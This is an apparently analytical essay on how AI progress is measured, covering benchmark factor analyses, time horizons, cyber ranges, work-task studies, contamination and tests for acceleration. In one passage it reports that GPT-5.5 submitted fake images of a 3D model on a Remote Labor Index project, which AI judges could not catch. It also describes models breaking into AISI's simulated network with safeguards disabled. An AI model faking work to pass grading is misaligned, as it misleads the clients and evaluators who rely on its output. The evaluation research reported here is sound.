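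In one test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, as they should if they measure a separate ability, and found that they do not. Each of the twelve benchmarks contributes one unit of variance. The first component accounts for 9.53 of the twelve units and the second for 0.91, below the minimum of 1.57 that parallel analysis would require to keep a second component. After Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, there was still only one factor that passed.

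In his other test, he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. The simplest version used a model's average score, and a richer version used three factors. He estimated the factors from some of the models and tested the predictions on the rest, so the hidden scores couldn't leak into the calculation. The average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but probably not due to chance. If models' scores on a benchmark had a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical prediction error would fall from about 7.1 points to 6.5.

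The two results are compatible because the tests set very different standards. A second dimension passes the structural test only if it explains more than one and a half benchmarks' worth of variance, since a random table of this size could produce nearly that much. It passes the predictive test if it regularly improves predictions, even slightly. Similarly, overall athletic ability might explain most of the differences between decathletes, but giving extra weight to their discus results would predict their shot-put results a little better. A structural test on a small group of athletes could easily miss a separate throwing ability.

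Whether the extra factors improve predictions depends on the prediction method. They helped with two linear methods, which add up weighted inputs, but made predictions considerably worse with two methods based on decision trees, which split the AI models into groups at thresholds. Zhu wrote down his hypotheses in advance but didn't specify which method he would use. The linear methods were more accurate overall, which is a reasonable argument for trusting them, but their results would be more convincing if he had committed to those methods beforehand.

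Some of the improvement may also come from pairs of similar benchmarks. The twelve benchmarks include two versions of Terminal-Bench and the two versions of τ-Bench, and a model's result on one version helps predict its result on the other. Zhu did not hide all four economic benchmarks at once, which would have been a harder test. Similar pairs can't easily explain the smaller improvement on GDPval, though, because no other benchmark on the list closely resembles it.

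On average, the three factors improved predictions slightly more for the other eight benchmarks than for the economic ones, so Zhu's results don't suggest that paid work requires one extra ability. Models instead seem to have small but consistent strengths and weaknesses of several kinds, which an average doesn't show.

### What the other dimensions might be

Researchers disagree about how many further factors there are, partly because they use different rules for deciding how many to keep. Zhu reports that Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, while Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, using a rule that tends to keep more factors than parallel analysis.

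Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names a second dimension after Anthropic's Claude models. This fits Ho and colleagues' finding that the errors of a single scale differ by developer. Such a dimension could reflect a developer's choice of training data rather than a distinct ability. If Anthropic spends more on coding and another company spends more on images, their models will differ consistently even if neither skill is naturally connected to the other skills in its group.

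Comparisons with people provide clearer evidence against a single scale, because no single ranking of people and models fits their scores on every test. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, skilled people without training in the field score 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Experts score 81%, and the best model scores 95%. On abstract visual puzzles such as ARC-AGI, most people score close to 100%, and many models do far worse.

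A four-dimensional extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from summer 2026, was a response to this problem. It rates each test-taker on four abilities, which roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks that require independent work, and older question-answering tests. The test-takers include groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark weights the four abilities differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. By this measure, the best models are above every human group in scientific knowledge but still below experts on abstract puzzles.

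The four-dimensional version predicts left-out scores much better than a single scale does, though including people may account for part of that advantage. Its four abilities are also uncertain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and repeated runs of the calculation agreed on the four abilities only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as average adults at everything, and that new versions of a model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups at different levels. The ability for older tests may be partly an artefact, because nobody has run the tests that define it most clearly on the newest models.

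Kearns asked whether the general factor is a measure of model size. Among the 4,395 models whose sizes he had, size explained 47% of the variation in scores on the dominant factor. He then built a statistical model that included size explicitly and used an S-shaped relationship between ability and scores. Three factors replaced the dominant one, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion caused by size.

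His results don't quite support this. When he used the S-shaped relationship without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41%, 37% and 14%, so the dominant factor disappeared because the assumed relationship changed. All three new factors also rise with model size, so the common trend remains but is spread across them. The finding still matters because the same scores can produce either one dominant factor or several large ones, depending on a technical choice that most readers would never notice.

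### Why a general factor need not mean broad gains

All these studies compare different models, so they can't show whether training a model on coding makes it better at maths. Testing that would require training a model on coding and measuring how its maths score changes. A general factor could exist because most tasks draw on one underlying ability or because developers improve many separate abilities at the same time, and a correlation table looks much the same in either case. Psychologists have had the same argument about people since 1916, when Godfrey Thomson showed that tests can correlate simply because they draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities.

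For AI models, the most obvious common cause is time. Suppose the invented table also included an old model, F, that scored 10 on both benchmarks. The first component would then explain 92% of the variance instead of 75%. The other five models would be as specialised as before, but the large gap between F and the rest would dominate the calculation. Studies that include models released over several years contain many such gaps.

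Researchers can partly correct for newer models being better by subtracting the score expected from a model's release date. In Krakauer's sample of 19 models, this reduced the first component's share of variance from 90% to 77%. In Zhu's data, it reduced the largest factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points. A dominant factor remained in both cases, so newer models being better doesn't fully explain it.

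Models with the same release date can still differ in how much their developers spent on them. A company may release a large model and a small, cheap one on the same day, and the large one will usually be better at nearly everything. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Among 58 models with known training compute, Zhu found that also adjusting for compute didn't further reduce the general factor. Correcting for release date and size is imperfect because it might also remove real improvements that are broad.

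The choice of benchmarks also matters. These studies usually include only benchmarks with results for many models, which favours popular text-based tests with automatic scoring. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because requiring it would have cut his sample from 96 to at most 66. A factor that is general across these benchmarks may not extend to other kinds of work, such as choosing research projects.

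Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that psychologists use to examine specific mental abilities. Models' combined scores on the three tests had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on the image version of one test, in which the model must complete a visual pattern, had a correlation of only 0.09 with that average. This second figure comes from about ten models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result tentatively suggests that a different choice of tests could make the general factor look much weaker.

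A factor found among past models may also stop explaining scores when developers change what they train for. In people, vocabulary is a good indicator of general intelligence, but memorising word lists doesn't make someone better at geometry. Rank and colleagues found something similar in their PostTrainBench experiments. An agent that trained small models for one test at a time produced a very large gain on function calling but only a small one on competition maths. The researchers didn't report how training for function calling affected maths scores, which would test more directly whether gains carry over.

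This matters for AI research automation because companies have strong reasons to concentrate on coding and research tasks. If they did, coding scores could rise quickly while other abilities improved slowly. Someone relying on a general factor estimated from older models would then wrongly conclude that the other abilities had kept pace.

### When a general factor is still useful

A factor can be useful for prediction even if nobody knows what causes it. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, used the same software to test 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. Their statistical method estimates a general ability and several more specific ones for each model. They repeatedly set ten models aside and predicted their scores on 112 tasks without using those models' results on those tasks. After only 16 well-chosen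 questions, the predictions were off by less than seven percentage points on average. The method predicted scores better than a version with only one ability, which is consistent with Zhu's finding that the smaller dimensions contain useful information.

If 16 questions can predict scores on over a hundred tasks, the general factor clearly captures something real about the models. However, Krumdick and colleagues chose the ten models at random, so developers had probably trained them in much the same ways as the other 55. The main analysis also left out reasoning models. The results therefore show that the method works well for more models of the same kind, which can reduce the cost of testing, but not that it would work for a new model with an unusual focus on coding.

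A test in Kearns's thesis comes closer to this situation. He hid one of the 19 tasks at a time, used the weakest 80% of models on that task to learn how it related to the others, and then predicted the scores of the top 20%. Predictions based on factors had an average squared error of 1.16 on his transformed scale, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The pattern among weaker models therefore predicted stronger models' scores fairly well, and far better than size did. This suggests that the factors capture more than size.

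The advantage of factors over principal components is not statistically significant, and about 70% of it comes from a single task. More importantly, the predictions were very inaccurate on some tasks. On a logic task called Web of Lies, the squared error was ten times as high for the top models as for the rest. Some increase is normal, because the top models on any task include some that were lucky, but a tenfold increase suggests that the task relates to the others differently among strong models.

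Errors like these can help distinguish broad gains from narrow ones. Testers can estimate a new model's general ability from some benchmarks and use that estimate to predict its scores on others. If the gain is broad, the predictions should be about right. If the model consistently scores lower than predicted outside coding, its gain is probably narrow, even if its overall score is a record. The check works only if the estimate excludes the benchmarks being predicted.

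## Comparing gains across domains and on unfamiliar tests

To check whether a gain is broad, we need results from very different kinds of work. Researchers have published many such results, but in units that are hard to compare, such as doubling times, success rates and percentages of projects finished. They have also built tests that developers can't easily prepare for.

### Time horizons outside software

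In July 2025, METR estimated AI models' time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, covering fields such as science questions, maths contests, computer use and self-driving. For several benchmarks, it had only each model's overall score, not its results on individual tasks. For these, METR assumed that success fell with task length at about the same rate as on its software tasks, where each doubling of length divided the odds of success by about 1.8. It then looked for the horizon that would produce the model's score.

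Suppose every task on a benchmark takes a person ten minutes and a model completes 77% of them. Under METR's assumption about how fast success falls with task length, the model's horizon is two doublings longer than the tasks, or 40 minutes, although it never attempted a 40-minute task. If success fell half as fast, the same score would imply a horizon of 160 minutes. The human times were also rough. Kwa, who did this work for METR, timed himself on maths problems and used his own practice times for some of the programming problems.

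Despite these errors, the growth rates were fairly similar. In science questions, maths contests and programming, horizons were between about 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. In operating websites and desktop software, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is between five and six doublings, so computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

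Similar growth rates are some evidence of broad gains, but the large gaps in level also matter. METR points out that when AI could automate AI research will probably depend on the last skills it acquires, and these benchmarks test few skills at which AI was still weak. Benchmark designers also tend to choose tasks that are easy to score and likely to see progress soon. The data are now well over a year old, but METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

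A time horizon makes no sense for some tasks. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, because a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. METR recommends reporting the percentage of correct answers instead in such cases.

### Cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a separate series for cybersecurity. Its tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and the longest takes an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives 80% horizons, with every model limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate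 between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period. The agreement between the cybersecurity and software series supports both, but the two fields use many of the same skills, and a computer can check the results in both. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to score.

Two models from spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did far better than the trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell how much better, because Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks that take eight hours or more. The token limit makes models comparable, but it holds back newer models most, since they gain more from a larger budget. A trend measured with a fixed low token budget may therefore understate progress.

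AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to break into. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has no planted route of attack. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network in every run that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did.

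The range was unfamiliar to all three models, so memorised answers can't explain the result. But it was easier than a real company's network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody was defending the range, that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens, about 29 times the limit in the other series, so the two sets of results don't belong on one trend line.

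### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

MIT FutureTech, a research group, studied a much wider range of work. In March 2026 it published preliminary results from over 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings by workers. A July version, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), expanded this to 6,648 tasks and more than 60,000 ratings. Its title contrasts crashing waves, in which models go quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at a small set of tasks, with rising tides, in which they improve gradually at many tasks together.

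The tasks come from O\*NET, the database of US jobs that also inspired Epoch AI's list. The researchers kept tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote up to two examples of each. Five of 41 models answered each example, and people with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant the answer was at least minimally sufficient, so that a manager would accept it without changes.

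Models reached that standard 60% of the time on average. Success depended little on how long a task takes a person. Making a task ten times longer reduced the expected success rate from 60% to about 53%. The same change would reduce it from 60% to about 34% on METR's software tasks, based on the slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data. Mertens and colleagues tested whether errors in the reported task times could explain the difference and found that the typical error would have to be implausibly large. They suspect that the kind of task matters more, since many of METR's tasks have one correct result, unlike many of theirs.

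Newer models outperformed older ones by roughly the same amount on short and long tasks. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about 90 minutes rose from 60% to 70%. Gains were also similar across most groups of jobs, from management to community services. This is the best evidence that progress in this period was broad, at least for work that consists of writing text answers.

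The study also shows why doubling times are a poor way to compare domains. When success barely depends on task length, a small improvement in success rates greatly increases the length of task models can do at a given success rate. Mertens and colleagues calculate that this length doubled every 2.7 months, compared with METR's estimate of about four months. If success fell as steeply with length as in METR's data, the same gain of about nine percentage points a year would double it only about every ten months. In the March version of the study, the doubling time was 3.8 months, although the yearly gain in success rates was almost the same. The researchers prefer to measure progress by success rates.

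The study's method leaves out much of what makes work difficult. Each prompt contained all the necessary information, and models had to answer in no more than 700 words, without opening files or asking questions. This may be why models did no better than average on computing and mathematical jobs (56%), despite the effort developers put into coding. The best models in the study are from 2025, so its results can't show whether gains stayed broad as companies automated more of their research.

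### Paid projects

Other tests compare AI output with finished professional work. OpenAI's GDPval covers far fewer occupations than the MIT study, 44 in the US, but it compares models' output with what human professionals produced for the same tasks. The Remote Labor Index, by CAIS and Scale AI, uses whole commissions from the freelance website Upwork. Its 240 projects come from 358 freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. People judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

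The projects took people 29 hours on average, but half took less than 11.5 hours, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site. The table combines that article's figures with the 10 November ranking in Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?*, from a Dutch news site.

| Date | Best system | Projects finished to a client's standard |
|---|---|---|
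| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

CAIS describes this as a doubling every three months, which matches the figures. But a percentage can't keep doubling, and one more doubling would take the score to 83%.

Part of the rise up to July came from a better harness. CAIS added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections until it approved the work or the budget ran out. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for other models, because its tokens cost more. These changes suit a test of what AI can do for a client, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gain came from the models.

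Scale AI reports that AI does best at sound, images, written reports and data collection. Projects with many files that must be consistent, such as house plans, remain the hardest, and programming projects also often fail. So the gains were not confined to coding. The models also rank quite differently than they do on general tests. In November, GPT-6 Astra finished 20.8% of projects, about half as many as Fable 5.2, though the two were only five points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

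CAIS also tried using AI judges, which it calibrated on older models and then applied to newer ones. The judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the model itself. The same error in the companies' own AI judging would make their reported success rates rise faster than the true rates.

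Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to AI research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) broke tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects into requirements. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the top two on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. Both results can be true, because a research plan may meet two thirds of the requirements and still be useless if the main experiment doesn't answer the question.

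### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

Developers might have trained their models on tasks like many of those above. The nonprofit ARC Prize tries to prevent this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive environments that a model must explore and work out for itself what to do. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% by July.

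In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the information kept between steps. OpenAI announced the higher score in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Astra's 99.9% is almost 70 percentage points higher than Opus 5's 30.2%, but about 37 of those points are the difference between Astra's own two scores, so less than half of the gap is a like-for-like gain. MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, makes a similar objection to OpenAI's launch chart, which compares the 99.9% with scores that older models achieved under less favourable conditions.

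Both scores are correct. People who use Astra in OpenAI's products may get similar memory features, so 99.9% may fairly describe what they can do with it. The 62.7% is better for comparing models, but even a standard harness may put a model at a disadvantage if its developer trained it to work with different tools. The safest approach is to test the old and new models in both harnesses. If the new model scores higher in both, the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two harnesses is used.

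### FrontierMath and corrected problems

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, had 50 problems in July 2025, and the best score was about 5%. After finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 with 43 problems in Tier 4. Three months later GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43, a score of 97.6%, which Latent Space also reported at the model's launch. Astra later solved the last problem.

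The two scores come from different sets of problems, so the corrections might account for some of the rise. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every error made a problem impossible to get right and that Tier 4 had the same error rate as the whole set. The highest possible score on the old version would then have been 58%, and a model that scored 5% would have solved about 9% of the sound problems. The real rise would still be large, from about 9% to 98%.

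The correction would raise a strong model's score far more. In the same extreme case, a model that could solve every sound problem would go from 58% to 100% without improving. A chart that joined the old and new scores into one line would show a sudden jump in the month of the correction. To avoid this, testers can run older models on the new version or recalculate the old scores using only the problems that remain.

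### Private and newly written problems

Testers often keep problems private so that models can't learn the answers from the internet, but developers can still prepare for the test in other ways. Testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to the company's computers, so testers have to trust the company not to keep them. Developers can also write thousands of similar problems, or choose among versions of a model by their scores on the private set.

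A model can't have trained on problems written after its training finished, even if the test set later leaks. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps adding recent programming problems. But new problems go out of date, because the next generation of models may train on them.

According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra may have remembered the older vulnerabilities. But the new problems may also be harder, since OpenAI built the new version because scores on the original no longer distinguished between models. Running an older model on both versions would help show which explanation is right. If it also scored much lower on the new version, both on problems published before its training and on those published after, difficulty would be the likelier explanation.

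| Precaution | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | Learning published answers | Training on similar problems, or a leak |
| Problems written after training | Remembering the answers | Training on the same type of problem |
| A new type of task | Practice on that type | Using skills from familiar tasks; practice once the type is public |

Only a new type of task tests whether a gain carries over to something developers didn't prepare for. ARC-AGI-3 was close to being such a task in March 2026. Developers then had six months to build their own practice environments, so the rise from 0.5% by September is weaker evidence of a broad gain than a high score on the first day would have been.

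### Reed's argument for narrow gains

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AI takes over much of AI research, the gains will be concentrated where success is easy to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In his view, an AI that improves itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would only appear to approach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of people.

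Reed argues that models get good at what they can practise. Companies build practice tasks one at a time, and he cites a firm whose engineers spend about a week on each task to fix one weakness they have observed in a model. He takes this as a sign that training on such tasks doesn't generalise well. He considers coding an exception because programmers have left an enormous record of the work itself. For most other work, such as negotiating or running a company, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of each step and whether it succeeded. Reed compares learning from such material to learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

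Reed expects three objections. The first is that future models will need much less data, but he answers that this doesn't help if the relevant data don't exist. The second is that AI could simulate the missing experience. Reed thinks an isolated AI couldn't tell whether its simulation was accurate, and points out that human programmers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench repairs that automatic graders accept. He adds that some market information exists only once people make real choices. The third is that AI researchers could invent a method for learning quickly on the job. Reed replies that they would need a wide range of real problems to find out which method works.

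Reed's last reply is probably his weakest. A data centre contains many different problems, including games, proofs, software and simulated machines, and a learning method that worked on all of them might also work elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar, since a model has to discover how each environment works. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Reed could respond that even these environments have a clear goal and a score, which negotiations often lack.

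Some evidence also suggests that skills carry over. In the launch material that thezvi quotes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic reports that the model got much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. It also reports that the model beat most AI systems built specifically for robotics on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot. If this holds up, practice alone can't easily explain it. But this is a developer's claim about its own model, and training on images, code or other robot tasks could have taught much of the skill.

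The broad gains in the MIT study and the Remote Labor Index are compatible with Reed's argument, though they seem to count against it. Companies made those gains while selling their models to customers in many fields, which is how he thinks they will get the data they need. But those sales also weaken his practical conclusion. If companies already have customers in nearly every field, they could collect the missing data much faster than an isolated laboratory could, at least in fields where customers agree to share it.

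Reed's argument is also consistent with fast progress in AI research, because much of that work is coding and produces measurable results. The shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that even in AI research, progress is limited where the work can't be scored automatically. Reed's view would look much less plausible if, as companies automated more of their research, models improved as much in fields with few records and no automatic scoring as in coding.

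### Judging whether a gain is broad

The following procedure uses these lessons to compare a new model with its predecessor.

1. Choose several benchmarks from each of at least four separate domains. They should include one that developers have little commercial reason to train for. Two versions of the same coding test count as one, and benchmarks on which the older model already scores above 90% are of little use.
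2. Run both models with the same harness and the same budget. Because a low budget can hide progress, it is worth repeating the tests with a much larger one. Testers should also record the exact version. AISI saw a later version of Claude Mythos Preview complete a range that the earlier version had not.
3. Estimate capability separately in each domain, with the kind of curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The scales need a common unit, for example one on which earlier generations of models gained the same amount in every domain on average.
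4. Subtract the older model's estimates from the newer model's and compare the changes, taking account of their uncertainty.
5. Predict both models' scores on tests that played no part in the estimates, and then run those tests. At least one should be in the domain with the largest gain and one outside it.

Suppose a model's predecessor stood at 150 in every domain, and the new model has these results.

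| Domain | Previous model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 150 | 160 | +10 |
| Mathematics | 150 | 158 | +8 |
| Knowledge | 150 | 151 | +1 |
| Visual puzzles | 150 | 149 | −1 |
| Average | 150 | 154.5 | +4.5 |

An announcement that the model had gained 4.5 points would be accurate but misleading, because no domain's gain was close to that. Coding and mathematics gained nine points on average, while knowledge and visual puzzles gained nothing. The headline gain also depends on how the index weights each domain. An index that gave coding 40% of the weight, mathematics 30%, knowledge 20% and visual puzzles 10% would show a gain of 6.5 points for the same model.

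Testers need precise estimates to tell whether the difference between domains is real. If each estimate has a typical error of two points, and the errors are independent, the nine-point difference between the two pairs of domains has a typical error of about 2.8 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. If testers had only one benchmark per domain and each estimate had a typical error of four points, the difference would have a typical error of about 5.7 points, and they couldn't be confident that the gain was narrow.

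Held-out tests can show that a gain is larger or smaller than public tests suggest. For example, a private coding test might have a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 160, estimated from older models' results. Based on public tests, the previous model should score about 27% and the new one 50%. If the previous model scores 27% but the new one scores only 38%, the new model's capability on this test is about 155. Only half of its apparent gain in coding has then carried over to unfamiliar problems, and the rest may have come from preparation for the public tests.

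A test outside coding and mathematics, such as planning a small research project, might have the same slope and a difficulty of 150. The previous model should score 50% on it. The new model would score about 61% if its average gain of 4.5 points applied to everything, but only about 50% if the gain was narrow. Telling these apart would take a fairly large test, because with 100 tasks each score has a typical error of about five percentage points.

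A gain that is narrow in this sense can still matter for AI research automation, since better coding and mathematics would help with building and running experiments. However, one comparison covers only one step in a developer's plans. If the next model gained ten points in knowledge and visual puzzles and none in coding, the two releases together would be a fairly even improvement. Testers should therefore repeat the comparison over several generations before concluding that progress has become narrower.

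## Whether AI progress has sped up, and whether automation is the cause

Models can improve every year at a constant pace, so analysts test for a speed-up by checking whether the trend line through several years of record scores gets steeper. If it does, they still have to find out why, because AI labour is only one of several possible causes.

### Fitting one line or two

The usual test for a speed-up is to fit one straight line to the record scores, then two lines with different slopes, and compare the results. Suppose an index is 0, 8, 16, 31 and 46 in successive years, rising by 8 points a year at first and by 15 later. The best single line rises by 11.5 points a year. It is about four points too high in the middle year and three points too low at both ends. Extended to the next year, it reaches 55, while the faster trend reaches 61.

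Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of the four measures of AI capability it tested: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon and an index of maths benchmarks. It checked whether two trend lines predicted scores left out of the fitting better than one line did. This is fairer than comparing how well they fit the data, because two lines can follow random errors and so always fit at least as well as one, even if the trend hasn't changed. The three results aren't independent, since the ECI also includes maths tests.

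Ho and colleagues used software to estimate when the pace of AI progress changed, which gave a date of April 2024. Progress rose from 0.352 units a year on the paper's scale before that date to 0.689 after it, or from roughly 8 to 16 index points a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2 for an acceleration, and it fell to about 1.7 when they included the sparse data from before 2023. With a later dataset, Epoch AI found growth of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, an increase of about 90%. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, but by 40%, starting in October 2024.

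All of this assumes that a one-point gain represents as much progress at 120 as at 160. *General capability*, an essay on how to measure AI progress, disputes that assumption. If points became easier to gain higher up the scale, steady progress would look like an acceleration. METR's series uses human working time instead of points, so the break in its trend makes it less likely that the scale explains all of the apparent acceleration.

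Since then, the public data have been closer to a straight line. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best scores had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason at length before answering. The latest record score implies a somewhat faster pace of 19 points a year, since Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 about 15 months after GPT-5 scored 150. But a rate based on two models is sensitive to small errors in either score. If Fable 5.2's true score were 170, the rate would be 16 points a year.

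### How soon a speed-up would show

Suppose growth on the index doubles overnight from 15 to 30 points a year.

| Months after the doubling | Gain at the old rate | Gain at the new rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 15 | 30 | 15 |

After three months the difference is under four points, so errors of a point or two matter. If two scores each have a typical error of 1.5 points, the gap between them has a typical error of about 2.1 points. Measured over three months, the yearly rate is then uncertain by about 8.5 points, more than half of the old rate. Measured over a full year, it is uncertain by about two points. A company that holds a model back for a month also shifts its score by more than a point relative to the trend.

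Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. They simulated models whose capability grew steadily until a chosen date and then accelerated, gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and checked whether the method detected the change. With a moderate amount of noise, it detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. Noise mattered more than the size of the acceleration. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

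However, the software also reported accelerations in data that had none, 38% of the time on average and from 14% to 54% depending on the conditions. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that the pace of progress has just doubled, and the test never misses a real doubling, an alarm should raise that estimate only to about 40%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. The simulated speed-ups were also sudden. Ho and colleagues think real ones may be gradual, and a test for a single break handles gradual changes poorly.

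### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI, from public and internal benchmarks. It can score models the public has never used, but its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the straight-line trend of the company's earlier models.

The size of the speed-up depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the break. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (1.86 times) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (4.28 times) with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from the second figure. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, and two months at 4.28 times the earlier rate equals about 8.6 months of progress at that rate.

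The 4.28 figure is weak evidence of a new trend, because Mythos Preview was the only record-setting model after that break. The article also estimates from Anthropic's chart that the score rose from about 153 to 161. A gain of that size would normally take about six months, so the jump is large but smaller than the title suggests. The article concludes that Mythos Preview is probably an outlier.

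Mythos Preview's gain may have come from Anthropic training a bigger model. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected that much of the gain came from larger or better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. A one-off increase in size would produce a jump without making later progress faster. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. That fits a one-off jump, but it is little evidence about whether Mythos Preview sped up research, since the model had hardly had time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

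Another objection is that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks. Ramez Naam used Claude to convert the scores to Epoch AI's public scale and found a less impressive jump. The article reports his conversion without verifying it, and notes that one older model's score didn't match the public figure. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that the two indices differ because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while at the top of the scale Epoch AI's depends more on maths. Todd would watch Anthropic's index most closely, because he thinks coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. But its greater emphasis on coding and agent tasks also makes it a worse guide to whether progress is broad.

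### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic also uses the index to apply its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules. The policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which means that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. A faster rise in the index isn't enough to meet the threshold, because Anthropic must also judge how much of the speedup came from AI.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify. It concluded that the gains were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance", but withheld the details. As a separate check, it combined its staff's estimate of a fourfold productivity uplift with an assumption about how much faster research goes when researchers get more done. This put the overall speed-up at less than twofold.

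That assumption has a large effect on the answer. Anthropic estimates that doubling progress would take an uplift of 40, ten times the reported 4. If progress rises with a fixed power of uplift, an uplift of 4 then makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, compared with about 1.75 under Redwood's rule. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model were reporting an average uplift of about 12. Under Anthropic's assumption, progress would be 1.6 times as fast. Under Redwood's rule, research would go 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast. Since two thirds of progress comes from research, overall progress would be about 2.9 times as fast. The same poll could therefore put Anthropic well below the threshold or well above it. METR considered the poll very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain isn't the same as the company's.

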